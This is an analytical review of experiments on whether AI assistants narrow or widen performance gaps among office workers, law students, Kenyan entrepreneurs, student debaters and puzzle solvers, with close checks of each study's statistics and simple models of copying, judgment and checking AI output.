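In Cruces and colleagues' data, spending more time was associated with a follow-up score about 0.65 SD higher, whether people used AI a lot or a little. Heavy AI use was associated with roughly another 0.2 SD, whether people spent more time or less. These figures suggest that effort and AI help are separate advantages, and that effort is the larger one. Cruces and colleagues conclude that follow-up scores were substantially higher only when heavy AI use was combined with sustained effort. That is true among heavy users, but people who spent longer and used little AI also did well.

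Participants chose how long to spend, so these results don't prove that effort caused the higher scores. The pattern holds after adjustment for education, age, gender and work experience, but people who take longer may also be more careful by temperament. Combining heavy AI use with little time was no more common among less educated participants (21%) than among more educated ones (24%).

### What people asked the AI to do

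Less educated people were just as good as more educated people at asking the assistant for the help that mattered most, which helps explain why the assisted gap shrank so much. Of the 562 people offered the assistant, 471 used it. In the chat logs, both education groups averaged about three messages and asked for help with about 61% of the parts of the task. Among people who used the assistant, the share of parts they asked about accounted on its own for 42% of the variation in task scores.

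The more educated participants gave more detailed instructions about how to reason through the problem, scoring 0.17 SD higher on an index of such instructions. They were also more likely to deliberately spread the work over several messages (22%, compared with 14% of the less educated). Both habits were associated with higher scores on the task. But someone one SD higher on the reasoning index scored only 0.25 SD better on the task, so even if the whole correlation were causal, the difference in instructions would account for roughly 0.04 of the remaining 0.14 SD gap.

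The more educated participants were also less likely to paste in the AI's whole answer (60% did, compared with 70% of the less educated). Cruces and colleagues suggest that working the AI's text into their own answers helped the more educated keep their lead. Their figures give this little support, because people who pasted the whole answer scored slightly higher than people who combined AI text with their own.

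### Law students and essay writers

A legal memo requires more reasoning than a business email. In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning* (2026), Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz ran a randomised trial with about 100 second- and third-year law students at the University of Minnesota, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They expected students who used AI to digest a body of law to understand it less well and struggle to apply it on their own.

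Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, a consultant's account that quotes from the paper, describes four tasks. The students had up to 75 minutes to read five sources on an unfamiliar legal topic and write a memo setting out the rule. They then had ten minutes to answer six multiple-choice questions without the sources. Next, they had an hour to write a second memo applying the rule to a client's situation, identifying the strengths and weaknesses of the client's case and answering counterarguments. Finally, they had 20 minutes to revise the second memo. Half the students used Gemini for the first memo, with instructions to read the sources themselves and check its output. Nobody could use it for the questions or the first draft of the second memo, but everyone used it for the revision.

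Gemini improved the first memo by 50% to 70%, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. Students who had used it also wrote better application memos afterward without it. In the American Arbitration Association's interview *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz says this advantage disappeared once he and his colleagues adjusted for the quality of the first memo. He infers that the AI had given students a better understanding of the law, which they carried into the next task.

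A simpler possible explanation is that the students could look at their first memo while they wrote the second, as Midwest Frontier AI points out. Those who had used Gemini therefore had better notes, which could improve the second memo even if the students understood nothing more. The closed-book questions are a better test of understanding because nobody had notes, and the two groups averaged 3.86 and 3.88 out of six, according to an article by the law firm AMS Shardul. Six questions could miss a modest difference in understanding. Still, the trial is better evidence that AI didn't harm comprehension than that it improved reasoning.

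A reader commenting on Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026), a post on a philosophy blog, objected that students without AI had too little time to absorb the material. Someone who appears to be Schwarcz replied that the sources came to only 12 pages and that these students used 69 of their 75 minutes on average, but acknowledged that nobody knows how the students divided their time between reading and writing. The average could also be that close to the limit because many students ran out of time. If time was tight, AI may have helped mostly by leaving more time to think, which would matter less to a lawyer without a deadline.

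The result most relevant to gaps came from the revision task, where students with weak memos improved them with Gemini and students with strong memos made theirs worse. AMS Shardul reports that the weakest gained nearly two points and that some of the strongest lost as many as eight. In what he calls speculation, Schwarcz suggests that tired students with 20 minutes left accepted changes that blurred careful wording, and didn't notice because they already knew what they had meant to say.

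Everyone used AI for the revision, so there was no comparison group that revised without it, and regression to the mean may explain part of the decline in the best memos. This weakens the finding but doesn't refute it. A researcher commenting on Lichtinger's essay describes an experiment with a similar result, in which low performers improved with AI and high performers declined. The researcher's explanation is that people who already know something about a problem have to reconcile the AI's material with their own, which takes effort and can confuse them.

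Among student essay writers, by contrast, AI helped everyone, and the less skilled gained more. In *From digital divide to equity-enhancing diffusion*, Forster, Kee and Li (2025) had students write one essay with ChatGPT and one without (final sample 170). They looked for signs that skilled writers used ChatGPT in more sophisticated ways but found none. This differs a little from the Argentine result, perhaps because students on similar courses vary less than adults with different amounts of schooling.

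The essay experiment is weaker evidence about reasoning than the legal one. A computer program scored the writing, and essays can score higher without being better argued. The experiment also compared only two essays per student, so regression to the mean may have affected the results.

### Why gaps narrow when the AI's text is nearly the finished product

In most of these experiments, the AI supplied the skill that weaker participants lacked, in a form they could hand in. An entrepreneur still has to act on good advice, but a person given a good email only has to send it. Most participants in Argentina did little more than that, and the less able they were to write the email themselves, the more they stood to gain.

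A simple formula captures the effect. Let s be the score a person would get alone, A the score the AI's draft would get, and a the share of the final score that comes from the draft. Then:

final score = (1 − a)s + aA

Suppose a person would score s working alone, the AI draft would score A, and the draft has weight a in the final work, so the person scores (1 − a)s + aA. If two people use the same draft in the same way, the gap between their scores shrinks to (1 − a) of its former size. Each person's score changes by a(A − s), which is larger for people who start lower.

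The Argentine figures give values of about 0.74 for a and 1.67 SD for A. The scores are what we would expect if the AI had contributed about three quarters of each answer. The formula has two unknowns and was fitted to two results, so the good fit is no evidence that it is correct. If it is roughly right, someone who would have scored 2 SD alone would lose about a quarter of an SD by relying on the AI this heavily, much as the strongest law students seem to have lost marks when they revised.

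The formula also shows that a gap can narrow while people's work gets worse. If A is low, everyone who relies on the AI does worse, and the strongest people lose the most because their unaided scores were highest. This could happen on a task like the consultants' misleading business case. A narrower assisted gap is therefore good news only if the weaker people's scores rose, as they did in Argentina, where the stronger group also gained.

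The formula doesn't account for people who can recognise a bad draft and will rely on it less, choosing a smaller a when A is low. It also assumes that the draft is close to the final product. That was not the case at the university debating competition, where debaters still had to argue the case themselves, and the stronger debaters gained more.

### What a finished answer reveals about thinking

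A boss would have rated the emails from the two groups of heavy AI users in Argentina about equally, and could not have told from them which writers could still explain the problem a few minutes later. An experiment that scores only the finished work therefore cannot establish whether the participants' thinking improved, got worse or stayed the same.

The follow-up tasks in Argentina and Minnesota get somewhat closer to an answer, but both used the problem that participants had just worked on with AI, so neither required people to apply what they had learned to a new subject. Both also took place within minutes or hours of the AI-assisted work. Schwarcz says in the American Arbitration Association interview that he worries more about what happens to lawyers who rely on AI for years, and that there are no data on it.

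We also learn little from these experiments about some parts of critical thinking. The researchers in Argentina supplied all the information, so nobody had to judge whether a source was trustworthy or notice that something was missing. Both there and in Minnesota, participants worked on a question someone else had chosen. Nobody in these trials had to do anything like working out a new legal framework for a client in a complicated situation. One commenter on Leiter Reports suggests that AI may help people apply a known framework but blunt what makes the best work on new ones distinctive.

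To find out whether AI had changed people's thinking, researchers would need to give them a new problem some time later, without AI or their earlier notes.

### Results from a shared task and wider inequality

The economist Lichtinger accepts that AI narrows gaps between people doing the same task but argues that we can infer little from this about inequality in the economy, where people do different tasks. At a law firm, for example, a new associate drafts memos while a partner deals with clients and decides on strategy. AI might help the associate write much better memos in an experiment, yet make the associate less likely to be hired if it can take over the memos. AI might also raise the productivity of well-paid office workers while doing little for people in lower-paid service jobs.

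Experiments that give people an AI assistant cannot detect such effects, because no participant can lose a job to it. Lichtinger cites his own research with Hosseini, which found that junior employment fell sharply in firms that adopted generative AI, relative to firms that did not, while senior employment hardly changed.

*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) compares American workers aged 22–24 with those aged 35–44. Between 2021–22 and late 2025, employment in AI-exposed industries, relative to other industries, fell about 16% more for the younger group than for the older one. But the same comparison shows similar falls around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, long before generative AI. In a second dataset, the decline almost disappeared when Meng and Chen calculated it differently. They conclude that they cannot attribute the decline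 to AI.

Cruces and colleagues do not dispute the limits Lichtinger describes. They deliberately held the task fixed because they could not otherwise separate what AI does to people's capabilities from what employers do in response, and they decline to predict wages from their results. They add that more educated people already use AI more, which could widen gaps even if equal access would narrow them. Lichtinger himself also makes an argument in the other direction. If AI lowers the expertise a job requires, more people can compete for it, which would tend to lower the pay of people the old requirements protected.

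The objection is sound for wages but weaker against conclusions about the assisted gap, because two people's reasoning can be compared only on the same task. It is relevant to thinking skill where it concerns who gets to practise. A junior analyst who no longer writes first drafts loses that practice, and someone who is never hired loses more. In a model like Aouad and colleagues', in which skill comes from effort, either loss could widen the unassisted gap between newcomers and experienced workers, even if AI made their work equally good on every task they both still did.

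## Field experiments in which users must choose and act on AI advice

Unlike the customer-support agents and consultants, a shopkeeper who asks an AI for business advice has to decide which suggestions to follow and then carry them out. Two randomised experiments from 2023 put people in a similar position, one with small businesses in Kenya and one at a debating competition in Spain. In both, the stronger participants gained more. Neither experiment tested people after taking the AI away, so both concern only the assisted gap.

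### An AI adviser for Kenyan businesses

For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues recruited 640 business owners through Facebook advertisements. The typical participant was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for about a year. A randomly chosen half got a WhatsApp contact that connected them to GPT-4. The researchers had instructed the model to act as a mentor to Kenyan entrepreneurs with little money and to answer each question with three to five practical suggestions. The other half got links to business training guides, which hardly anyone seems to have used.

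The study ran from May to November 2023, but participants had the AI only for the later part, roughly two and a half months according to Columbia Business School. The researchers asked about revenue and profit three times before handing out the AI and four times afterwards, and combined the answers into one index. They classed participants as low or high performers by whether they were below or above the median before the AI was handed out. They split the control group the same way, so regression to the mean should affect the treatment and control groups equally.

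On average, the AI had no detectable effect. The *Management Science* version of *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports that the effect was over 0.20 SD lower for low performers than for high performers. Low performers with the AI did nearly 10% worse than those without it, while high performers "may have benefited by over 15%".

The gain for high performers is the least certain part of this result. In the published appendix, its p-value is 0.07, or 0.09 after correcting for multiple tests, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The loss for low performers and the difference between the two groups are both statistically significant, with corrected p-values of 0.02. High performers' earnings vary so much that an average effect on them is hard to estimate precisely. In a 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues gave a range of −0.02 to 0.38 SD for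 the effect on high performers and −0.15 to −0.03 SD for low performers. Even if high performers gained nothing, the gap would still have widened, because low performers did worse.

The estimated difference shrank as the researchers revised the paper, from 0.27 SD in the 2024 drafts to "nearly 0.25" in the preprint *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* and "over 0.20" in the published version. The estimated loss for low performers grew from about 8% in the 2024 abstracts to nearly 10%. In a February 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues gave a range of 0.06 to 0.48 SD for the difference, which implies that the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.30 SD. The published estimate is smaller than that, so it is probably somewhat exaggerated.

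The result also depends somewhat on the scale. The researchers had planned to analyse a second version of the index, close to a logarithm, which reflects proportional changes, but it gave weaker results. They set it aside because it is very sensitive to periods when a business earned nothing, and because they wanted to know about absolute gaps. Both are good reasons, but the evidence that the gap widened is stronger for absolute differences in shillings than for proportional differences.

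### Questions, advice and choices

Low performers might have asked worse questions, received worse advice or made worse use of the same advice. Otis and colleagues analysed the chat logs and the participants' own descriptions of changes to their businesses to find out which.

The researchers found no clear difference between the questions that low and high performers asked. Among those who used the AI, the median low performer sent nine messages and the median high performer eight, and both groups asked about much the same topics, such as new business ideas, farming and finance. The researchers also trained a program to predict from the messages whether the sender was a high or low performer. In the 2024 draft, it was right 49.2% of the time, while always guessing the larger group would have been right 51.8% of the time. The same test on the AI's answers was right 48.2% of the time. Since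 the AI received only what people typed, similar questions should have led to similar advice.

Low performers did not ignore the advice either. A word in the advice a person received was 2.8 percentage points more likely to appear in their description of their business changes, after accounting for whether they had used the word in their questions. The link was slightly stronger among high performers.

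That leaves which advice people chose and how well they carried it out. The published appendix gives the share of owners whose descriptions mentioned discounts or advertising, and the share who mentioned the AI. In the table, the figures with AI combine the control group's average with the AI's estimated effect.

| | Low performers, no AI | Low performers, with AI | High performers, no AI | High performers, with AI |
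|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned discounts or advertising | 41% | 53% | 55% | 50% |
| Mentioned the AI | 0.6% | 2.5% | 0.6% | 11% |

With the AI, low performers discounted and advertised more often, but high performers did not. High performers used about 20% more uncommon words, such as "detergent" and "headphones", which suggests that their changes were more specific to their business. One cybercafé owner started renting out gaming accessories on the AI's advice. Otis and colleagues conclude that high performers picked suggestions that suited their business, while low performers picked generic ones that cut their revenue or raised their costs.

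The table also raises a problem for this explanation. High performers without the AI mentioned discounts or advertising slightly more often than low performers with it, so these can hardly be bad for business in general. They may suit a busy shop and hurt a struggling one, but that claim would need separate evidence. Otis and colleagues include a figure in which discounts lose money and gaming accessories make it, but they drew it to illustrate their argument and did not estimate it from the data.

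Two of the published conversations show what worse and better use of advice might look like. A milk seller from the low-performing half had lost customers after a price rise. The seller asked the AI what else to sell, received five options, and typed the number for other dairy products. The seller then struggled to find a reliable supplier, customers disliked the new products, and the yoghurt failed. The owner of a fast-food joint beside a minibus terminus, from the high-performing half, argued with the AI, objecting that unusual dishes would cost more than low-income customers could pay and that feedback from passing travellers might not be reliable. The owner later tried one special meal and called the returns "quite fair".

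Typing a number to hear more was about equally common in both groups, so these two people don't represent the whole result. The researchers also arrived at their explanation, that judgment made the difference, after seeing the data. The questionnaires they had planned in advance, on matters such as management practices and innovation, showed no consistent pattern. In their February 2024 draft, they gave a different explanation, that low performers asked for help with harder problems, but they dropped it in later versions. The evidence that the AI affected the two groups differently is therefore much stronger than the evidence that judgment was the reason.

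### A debating competition

Roldán-Monés (2024), in *When GenAI increases inequality*, tested the use of AI in debates among 142 undergraduates at two Spanish universities. All of them debated once without AI. Half, chosen at random, then got 20 minutes of training in ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 at the time, and could use it to prepare for two or three more debates on policies such as rent control. The rest could use only ordinary internet resources. Opponents and sides were also assigned at random. Each student spoke for three minutes and then had two minutes to answer the other side. Three judges who knew nothing about the experiment scored each recording out of 50.

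Scores were 0.15 SD higher on average with ChatGPT, a difference that could easily be due to chance in a sample of this size. Roldán-Monés then compared students with and without merit scholarships.

| | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scholarship | 30.5 | 31.0 | 0.5 |
| Scholarship | 30.2 | 33.8 | 3.6 |

The difference between the two gains is 3.1 points, or about 0.7 SD. That is far larger than the difference in Kenya but much less certain. Only about 21 students held a scholarship, and about nine of those had ChatGPT. Once Roldán-Monés adjusts for students' backgrounds, the difference is significant only at the 10% level.

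Without ChatGPT, scholarship students debated no better than other students, so the scholarship must have measured something other than debating skill, perhaps academic ability. ChatGPT created a gap in debating scores between the two groups.

First-round scores measure debating skill more directly. Students in the top half gained 2.36 points from ChatGPT, and students in the bottom half gained nothing. The paper reports this effect as 0.47 SD in one place and 0.8 SD in another. Dividing 2.36 by the standard deviation in its tables gives about 0.5. The split between halves is noisy because it rests on a single five-minute performance.

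Roldán-Monés argues that abler students got more out of the AI's material, and the judges' scores on separate criteria offer some support. Scholarship students with ChatGPT did better on credibility of evidence, rhetoric, refutation and strength of argument, by between 1.4 and 1.9 points out of 10 on each. The other students improved only in clarity, by about a quarter of a point, and their credibility scores fell slightly, though not significantly. One would expect this if only the abler students could tell sound evidence from the false or irrelevant material that ChatGPT often produced in early 2023. Scholarship students with ChatGPT were also much more likely than those without it to say they had had enough time to prepare.

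But these separate estimates are shaky. The total score is the sum of the five criteria, so the gains on the criteria should add up to roughly the gain in the total. For scholarship students, they add up to 6.6 points, while the table gives a total gain of 3.6. With so few students, the estimates evidently change a good deal with the details of the calculation. Roldán-Monés also suggests that weaker students wrote worse prompts, but the evidence is indirect, coming from judges' scores and a survey. In Kenya, where the researchers could read the messages, stronger and weaker users asked much the same things.

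### Does the advantage return when people cannot copy?

Both papers explain in similar ways why their results differ from those of the office experiments, in which people could hand in what the AI wrote. When people have to select from the AI's output, adapt it and act on it, those who are better at selecting and acting gain more from it. In Agrawal and colleagues' terms, this skill is mostly payoff judgment, not opportunity judgment.

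A simple calculation shows what the explanation requires. Suppose a good suggestion raises profit by G, a bad one lowers it by L, and an owner who follows one suggestion picks a good one with probability p. Then:

expected change in profit = pG − (1 − p)L

If G and L are both 20%, an owner who picks a good suggestion three times out of four gains 10% on average, and one who does so once in four loses 10%. An owner who has no judgment and picks at random from equal numbers of good and bad suggestions breaks even. So a lack of judgment alone doesn't explain why low performers in Kenya lost money. Either bad suggestions outnumbered good ones, or they lost more than good ones gained, or something drew low performers towards them. Discounting is a plausible example of a bad suggestion that attracted them, since it is easy to understand and needs no money up front.

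The calculation also suggests that the gap depends on the quality of the advice. If half the suggestions are good, someone who always chooses well does 20 percentage points better than someone who chooses at random. If nine in ten are good, choosing at random yields 16% and always choosing well yields 20%, so the difference falls to 4 points. A better AI would then narrow the gap that a mediocre one opened, unless the good suggestions varied widely in value.

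Task complexity alone does not fit the evidence well, although *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the research, puts more weight on it. The review suggests that the benefits of AI depend more on the user as tasks become more open-ended and ambiguous. But applying unfamiliar law to a client's case is complex, and the law students with the weakest memos improved most when they revised with AI. They could put the AI's text straight into their memos, whereas the Kenyan entrepreneurs had nothing comparable to submit.

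The debating result fits an explanation based on copying less neatly than it first appears to. The competition's rules allowed students to read their speech from paper or a screen, so a student could have read out an opening that ChatGPT had written. Only the two-minute reply clearly required something the AI could not supply in advance. If who gained depended on whether students could copy the AI's text, abler students should have gained mainly in refutation. Their gains in credibility and rhetoric were about as large, though the estimates are too imprecise to settle the point.

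Neither experiment varied whether people could hand in the AI's output, so the explanation rests on comparing different people doing different tasks with different AI models. A direct test would give everyone the same AI and the same business problem, then randomly assign half to submit a written plan and half to carry one out. If the explanation is right, the gap should narrow in the plans' marks and widen in the business results.

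### Judgment, money and circumstances

Otis and colleagues sorted people by revenue and profit, which reflect much more than judgment. Monthly profits before the experiment ranged from about $15 near the bottom of the sample to about $340 near the top. A café owner must buy gaming accessories before renting them out. Someone earning $15 a month may know that a new product line would work better than a discount but be able to afford only the discount. Otis and colleagues acknowledge in their February 2024 draft that owners may lack the resources to act on good advice. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Real AI Divide Isn’t Who Uses It Most* adds that firms in emerging markets often have less to fall back on when they make a mistake. Location, local competition and loyal customers could also make the same advice work for one business and fail for another.

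Familiarity with AI is a weaker alternative explanation. Just over a third of the participants already used ChatGPT at least once a week, and the researchers found no sign that prior use changed the assistant's effect. High performers also probably didn't take customers from low performers in the study, because the participants were spread across a country of more than 50 million people.

Researchers could separate the effects of judgment and money by asking owners to rate a set of suggestions before the experiment and giving some of them cash at random. If gains from the AI depend on judgment, good raters should gain more whether or not they get the cash. If gains depend on money, the cash should help low performers make use of the AI.

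The debating competition helps a little here, because students needed no capital to use a good argument and all had the same time to prepare. Money could still have mattered indirectly, for example through schooling, and scholarship students may have known more economics or tried harder. But the two experiments have different weaknesses, so it is somewhat reassuring that their results point in the same direction. Both researchers had also planned in advance to compare stronger and weaker participants, so they are less likely to have searched through many subgroups until one gave a striking result.

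### A disowned paper and the lack of replications

In November 2024, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) posted a paper on materials scientists at a large company. It reported that AI helped the best scientists most, because they could tell which of the materials it suggested were worth testing. For several months, this seemed to make the case for divergence much stronger. Otis and colleagues were proposing almost exactly the same explanation, and the paper appeared to confirm it among experts whose discoveries could be counted.

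MIT said in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, who are thanked in a footnote to the paper, said that nobody should rely on its findings. They noted that researchers were already discussing it extensively, although no journal had published it.

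The materials paper should no longer count as evidence for or against divergence. This weakens the case for divergence, because the paper had seemed to show directly that experts gain more by judging the AI's suggestions better. The Kenyan study infers this from descriptions of business changes, and the debating study infers it from judges' scores. Reviews that relied on the materials paper need to be reread without it, though it is not among the three cases of widening gaps that Benzell and Myers list.

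No direct replication of either the Kenyan or the debating experiment seems to have appeared by late 2026. *How Founder Expertise Shapes the Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Cao and Bhatia, 2025) examines a related question about founders' technical and managerial expertise. It relies on when AI became widely available and how much different kinds of digital venture use it, rather than on random assignment.

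The lack of replications is a particular problem because the AI has changed so much. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old, and the Kenyan assistant had no information about a business except what its owner typed into WhatsApp. A current model with access to the accounts might advise against a discount that would lose money, which would tend to narrow the gap by making results depend less on the owner's judgment. It might also propose more ambitious changes that only some owners have the skill or the money to carry out, which would tend to widen the gap. Experiments with the 2023 models cannot show which effect would be larger.

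## Experiments on who notices when the AI is wrong

The Kenyan and Spanish experiments suggest that stronger performers gain more because they are better at telling good AI output from bad. Neither could test this directly, because nobody knew for certain which suggestions were good. Psychologists can test it more directly by setting problems with known answers and comparing what people do when the AI is right with what they do when it is wrong. Their experiments are mostly about the assisted gap.

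### Planted errors

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) controlled when the AI was wrong. They ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using seven puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10.

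Participants with AI could open a chat window running GPT-4o beside each puzzle. For each puzzle, hidden instructions chosen at random made the model give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short, confident explanation. The table shows the share of puzzles that participants solved in the first experiment (359 people) and the third (450 people).

| | No AI | AI right | AI wrong |
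|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no incentives | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, incentives and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, a correct AI raised accuracy by 25 points and a wrong one lowered it by 14. These averages include the nearly half of puzzles on which people never opened the chat. Assuming the chat had no effect when unopened, consulting the AI raised accuracy by about 46 points when it was right and lowered it by about 27 when it was wrong.

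People who asked the AI followed it 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", adopting the AI's answer with little scrutiny. The 79.8% figure somewhat overstates the problem, because some participants would have given the same wrong answer without the AI. People without AI got more than half the puzzles wrong, and the AI's wrong answers were the ones that come to mind most easily. The 14-point loss is a better measure of the harm.

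In the third experiment, some participants earned a bonus for each correct answer and found out after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20% among the others. (*To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that prompts that force people to think first also reduce overreliance.) But the incentives and feedback also made people much better at solving puzzles alone, and wrong advice still lowered their scores by about 19 points relative to working without AI, compared with 12 points for the others. Each person attempted only one puzzle without AI, so the difference between 19 and 12 could be due to chance, but there is no sign that incentives removed the harm.

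Avoiding the AI was no better than using it freely, even though the AI was wrong about half the time. In the second experiment, of 485 people, participants without a time limit who asked the AI at most once solved 51.5% of the puzzles. Those who asked more often solved 80.0% when the AI was right and 20.4% when it was wrong, an average of about 50%. If the AI had been right 80% of the time and they had behaved the same way, they would have solved 68%. People chose how much to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

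### Who accepted the wrong answers

Shaw and Nave measured three traits that might predict who would accept a wrong answer: trust in AI, enjoyment of effortful thinking (which psychologists call need for cognition), and fluid intelligence (the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems). They measured fluid intelligence with a two-minute test.

When people in the three experiments asked the AI and it was wrong, they followed its answer 73% of the time, rejected it and solved the puzzle 20% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7% of the time. People who scored one standard deviation higher in fluid intelligence had 63% lower odds of following the wrong answer rather than correcting it. The odds were 54% lower for people one standard deviation higher in need for cognition, and more than four times as high for people one standard deviation higher in trust in AI.

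More intelligent participants seem to have been more selective about which AI answers they followed, not more distrustful in general. In the second experiment, trust predicted how often people followed the AI across right and wrong answers combined, but fluid intelligence did not. Selectivity matters because someone who rejects every answer avoids the AI's errors but also loses its correct answers.

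Across the experiments, whether the AI was right or wrong made less difference to people with higher fluid intelligence, so the gap between stronger and weaker reasoners was wider when the AI was wrong than when it was right. This doesn't prove that the wrong answers widened the gap beyond what it would have been without AI, because people with higher fluid intelligence tend to do better on such puzzles anyway.

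The finding on trust has a different weakness because participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles. Someone who had caught the AI making mistakes would probably report less trust. Some of the link may therefore exist because noticing errors lowered trust, not because low trust helped people notice errors.

The puzzles are also an unusual test because each has one tempting wrong answer, which the AI gave about half the time. In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw describes the experiments as "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map". If the AI were usually right, people might check it less and find its rarer mistakes harder to recognise.

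### When checking pays

The value of checking depends on how reliable the AI is. Suppose the AI answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A strong user notices half of the 20 errors and fixes 70% of those, which adds 7 correct answers for a score of 87%. A weak user notices a tenth of the errors and fixes 40% of those, which adds 0.8 for a score of 80.8%. If the two would score 70% and 40% alone, the AI has narrowed the gap between them from 30 points to 6.2, even though the strong user is much better at checking.

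With an AI that is right 98% of the time, the same habits produce scores of 98.7% and 98.1%, a gap of about 0.6 points. The AI makes too few errors for the strong user to gain much by catching them.

The calculation so far assumes that the strong user never rejects a right answer. Suppose instead that this user rejects a tenth of the AI's right answers and solves 70% of those questions alone. If the AI is right on 80 of 100 questions, the user rejects 8 right answers and, on average, answers 2.4 of those questions incorrectly, so the score drops from 87% to 84.6%.

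| | AI right 80% of the time | AI right 98% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Weak user | 80.8% | 98.1% |
| Strong user who rejects no right answers | 87.0% | 98.7% |
| Strong user who rejects a tenth of right answers | 84.6% | 95.8% |

At 98% reliability, the strong user who rejects a tenth of right answers does worse than the weak user, and worse than someone who accepts everything. The general formula is:

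score = r + (1 − r)cs − rf(1 − s)

Here r is the AI's reliability, c is the share of wrong answers the user rejects, f is the share of right answers the user rejects, and s is the chance that the user solves a rejected question alone. The second term is the user's gain from correcting errors, and the third is the loss from rejecting right answers. For the strong user in the bottom row, checking raises the score only while the AI is right less than about 92% of the time. If the AI were right 98% of the time, checking would raise the score only if this user were more than 21 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one.

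Real people distinguish the AI's wrong answers from its right ones much less sharply. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who asked the AI rejected 20.2% of its wrong answers and 7.3% of its right ones, a ratio of less than three. If they had solved 70% of the questions on which they rejected its answer, checking would have stopped improving their accuracy once the AI was right about 87% of the time. The 70% is fairly realistic, since people who rejected a wrong answer solved the question 74% of the time across the three experiments.

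Some evidence suggests that people using AI can do worse than the AI alone. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), people who solved logic problems with ChatGPT averaged 13.3 out of 20, slightly below ChatGPT's own 13.65. They still did far better than people without ChatGPT, who averaged 9.7. According to Fernandes and colleagues' summary, Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of 106 experiments found that adding AI improved results when people were already better than the AI, but the combination did less well as the AI got stronger.

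Economic models also predict that checking becomes less valuable as AI improves. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) shows that knowing where the AI goes wrong is less valuable when the AI is more reliable. In *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), correcting workers' beliefs about what the AI can do helps them most when the AI is medium-scale and barely helps when it is very small or very large. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, workers who underrate the AI avoid some harmful delegation, but they do more by hand and can miss real gains.

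Rare errors can still matter if they are very harmful. In the example, raising the AI's reliability from 80% to 98% cuts the gap between the two users to a tenth of its size. If each remaining error did ten times as much damage, the weak user would lose as much relative to the strong user as before.

Errors can also matter if they are hard to predict. An AI that is right 98% of the time overall might be right only 60% of the time on one kind of task, and the user may not know which kind. The consultants with GPT-4, for example, had no obvious warning that one business case would mislead it. On such tasks, a strong user who never rejects right answers would score 74% and the weak user 61.6%, a gap of over 12 points. But if the errors were so subtle that even the strong user missed them, there would be no gap.

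### Knowing how far to trust yourself

To decide whether to overrule the AI, people need some idea of how likely they are to be right themselves. Suppose two people each get 60% of questions right, but one is 60% confident on average and the other is 90% confident. When an AI that is right 80% of the time disagrees with them, the first will usually defer to it, and the second will often overrule it and be wrong. The first person is better calibrated, meaning their confidence is closer to their accuracy.

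In *The ABCs of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues tested whether calibration, meaning how closely people's average confidence matches their accuracy, predicts who gains from AI. Their online participants judged how likely it was that a person in a photograph was over 21. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) recounts that people with lower ability gained more from the AI, and that among people of equal ability, those who were better calibrated gained more. AI can therefore narrow the gap between more and less able people while favouring those who are better calibrated.

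*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* also tests for this pattern in 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. Radiologists who were less accurate on their own improved more with AI, and this link became stronger and statistically significant after adjustment for calibration. Adjustment would have this effect if more accurate radiologists also tended to be better calibrated, because their calibration would partly offset their smaller gain. Regression to the mean may also contribute.

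These studies don't show that making people better calibrated would help them. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) comes closer, because it compared people whose self-confidence had been calibrated with people who got no such help. When people in the calibrated group disagreed with the AI, they went with whichever side was more confident more often than the other group did. Their final answers were more accurate than the AI's, which were right 75% of the time, while the other group's were not. But the calibrated group was already right 78% of the time before taking the AI's advice, so better use of the advice explains only part of their advantage.

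AI could also make people worse at judging their own performance. Fernandes and colleagues tested this with 20 logic problems from the American Law School Admission Test. In their second study, 452 people solved the problems with or without GPT-4o and then estimated their scores. They were promised money for accurate estimates.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Actual score out of 20 | 9.7 | 13.3 |
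| Estimated score | 13.6 | 17.1 |
| Overestimate | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Standard deviation of actual scores | 3.6 | 2.4 |

Both groups overestimated their scores by about the same amount. In the first study, AI seemed to make overestimation worse, but Fernandes and colleagues compared their participants with people from another team's earlier experiment. The second study is the better test because it had its own group without AI. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 people, also found no significant difference between people with and without AI in how well they predicted their test scores.

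In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, access to the AI raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, but accuracy rose only from 46% to about 51%. The AI was wrong half the time but always sounded sure, so it may have inflated confidence more than an ordinary chatbot would.

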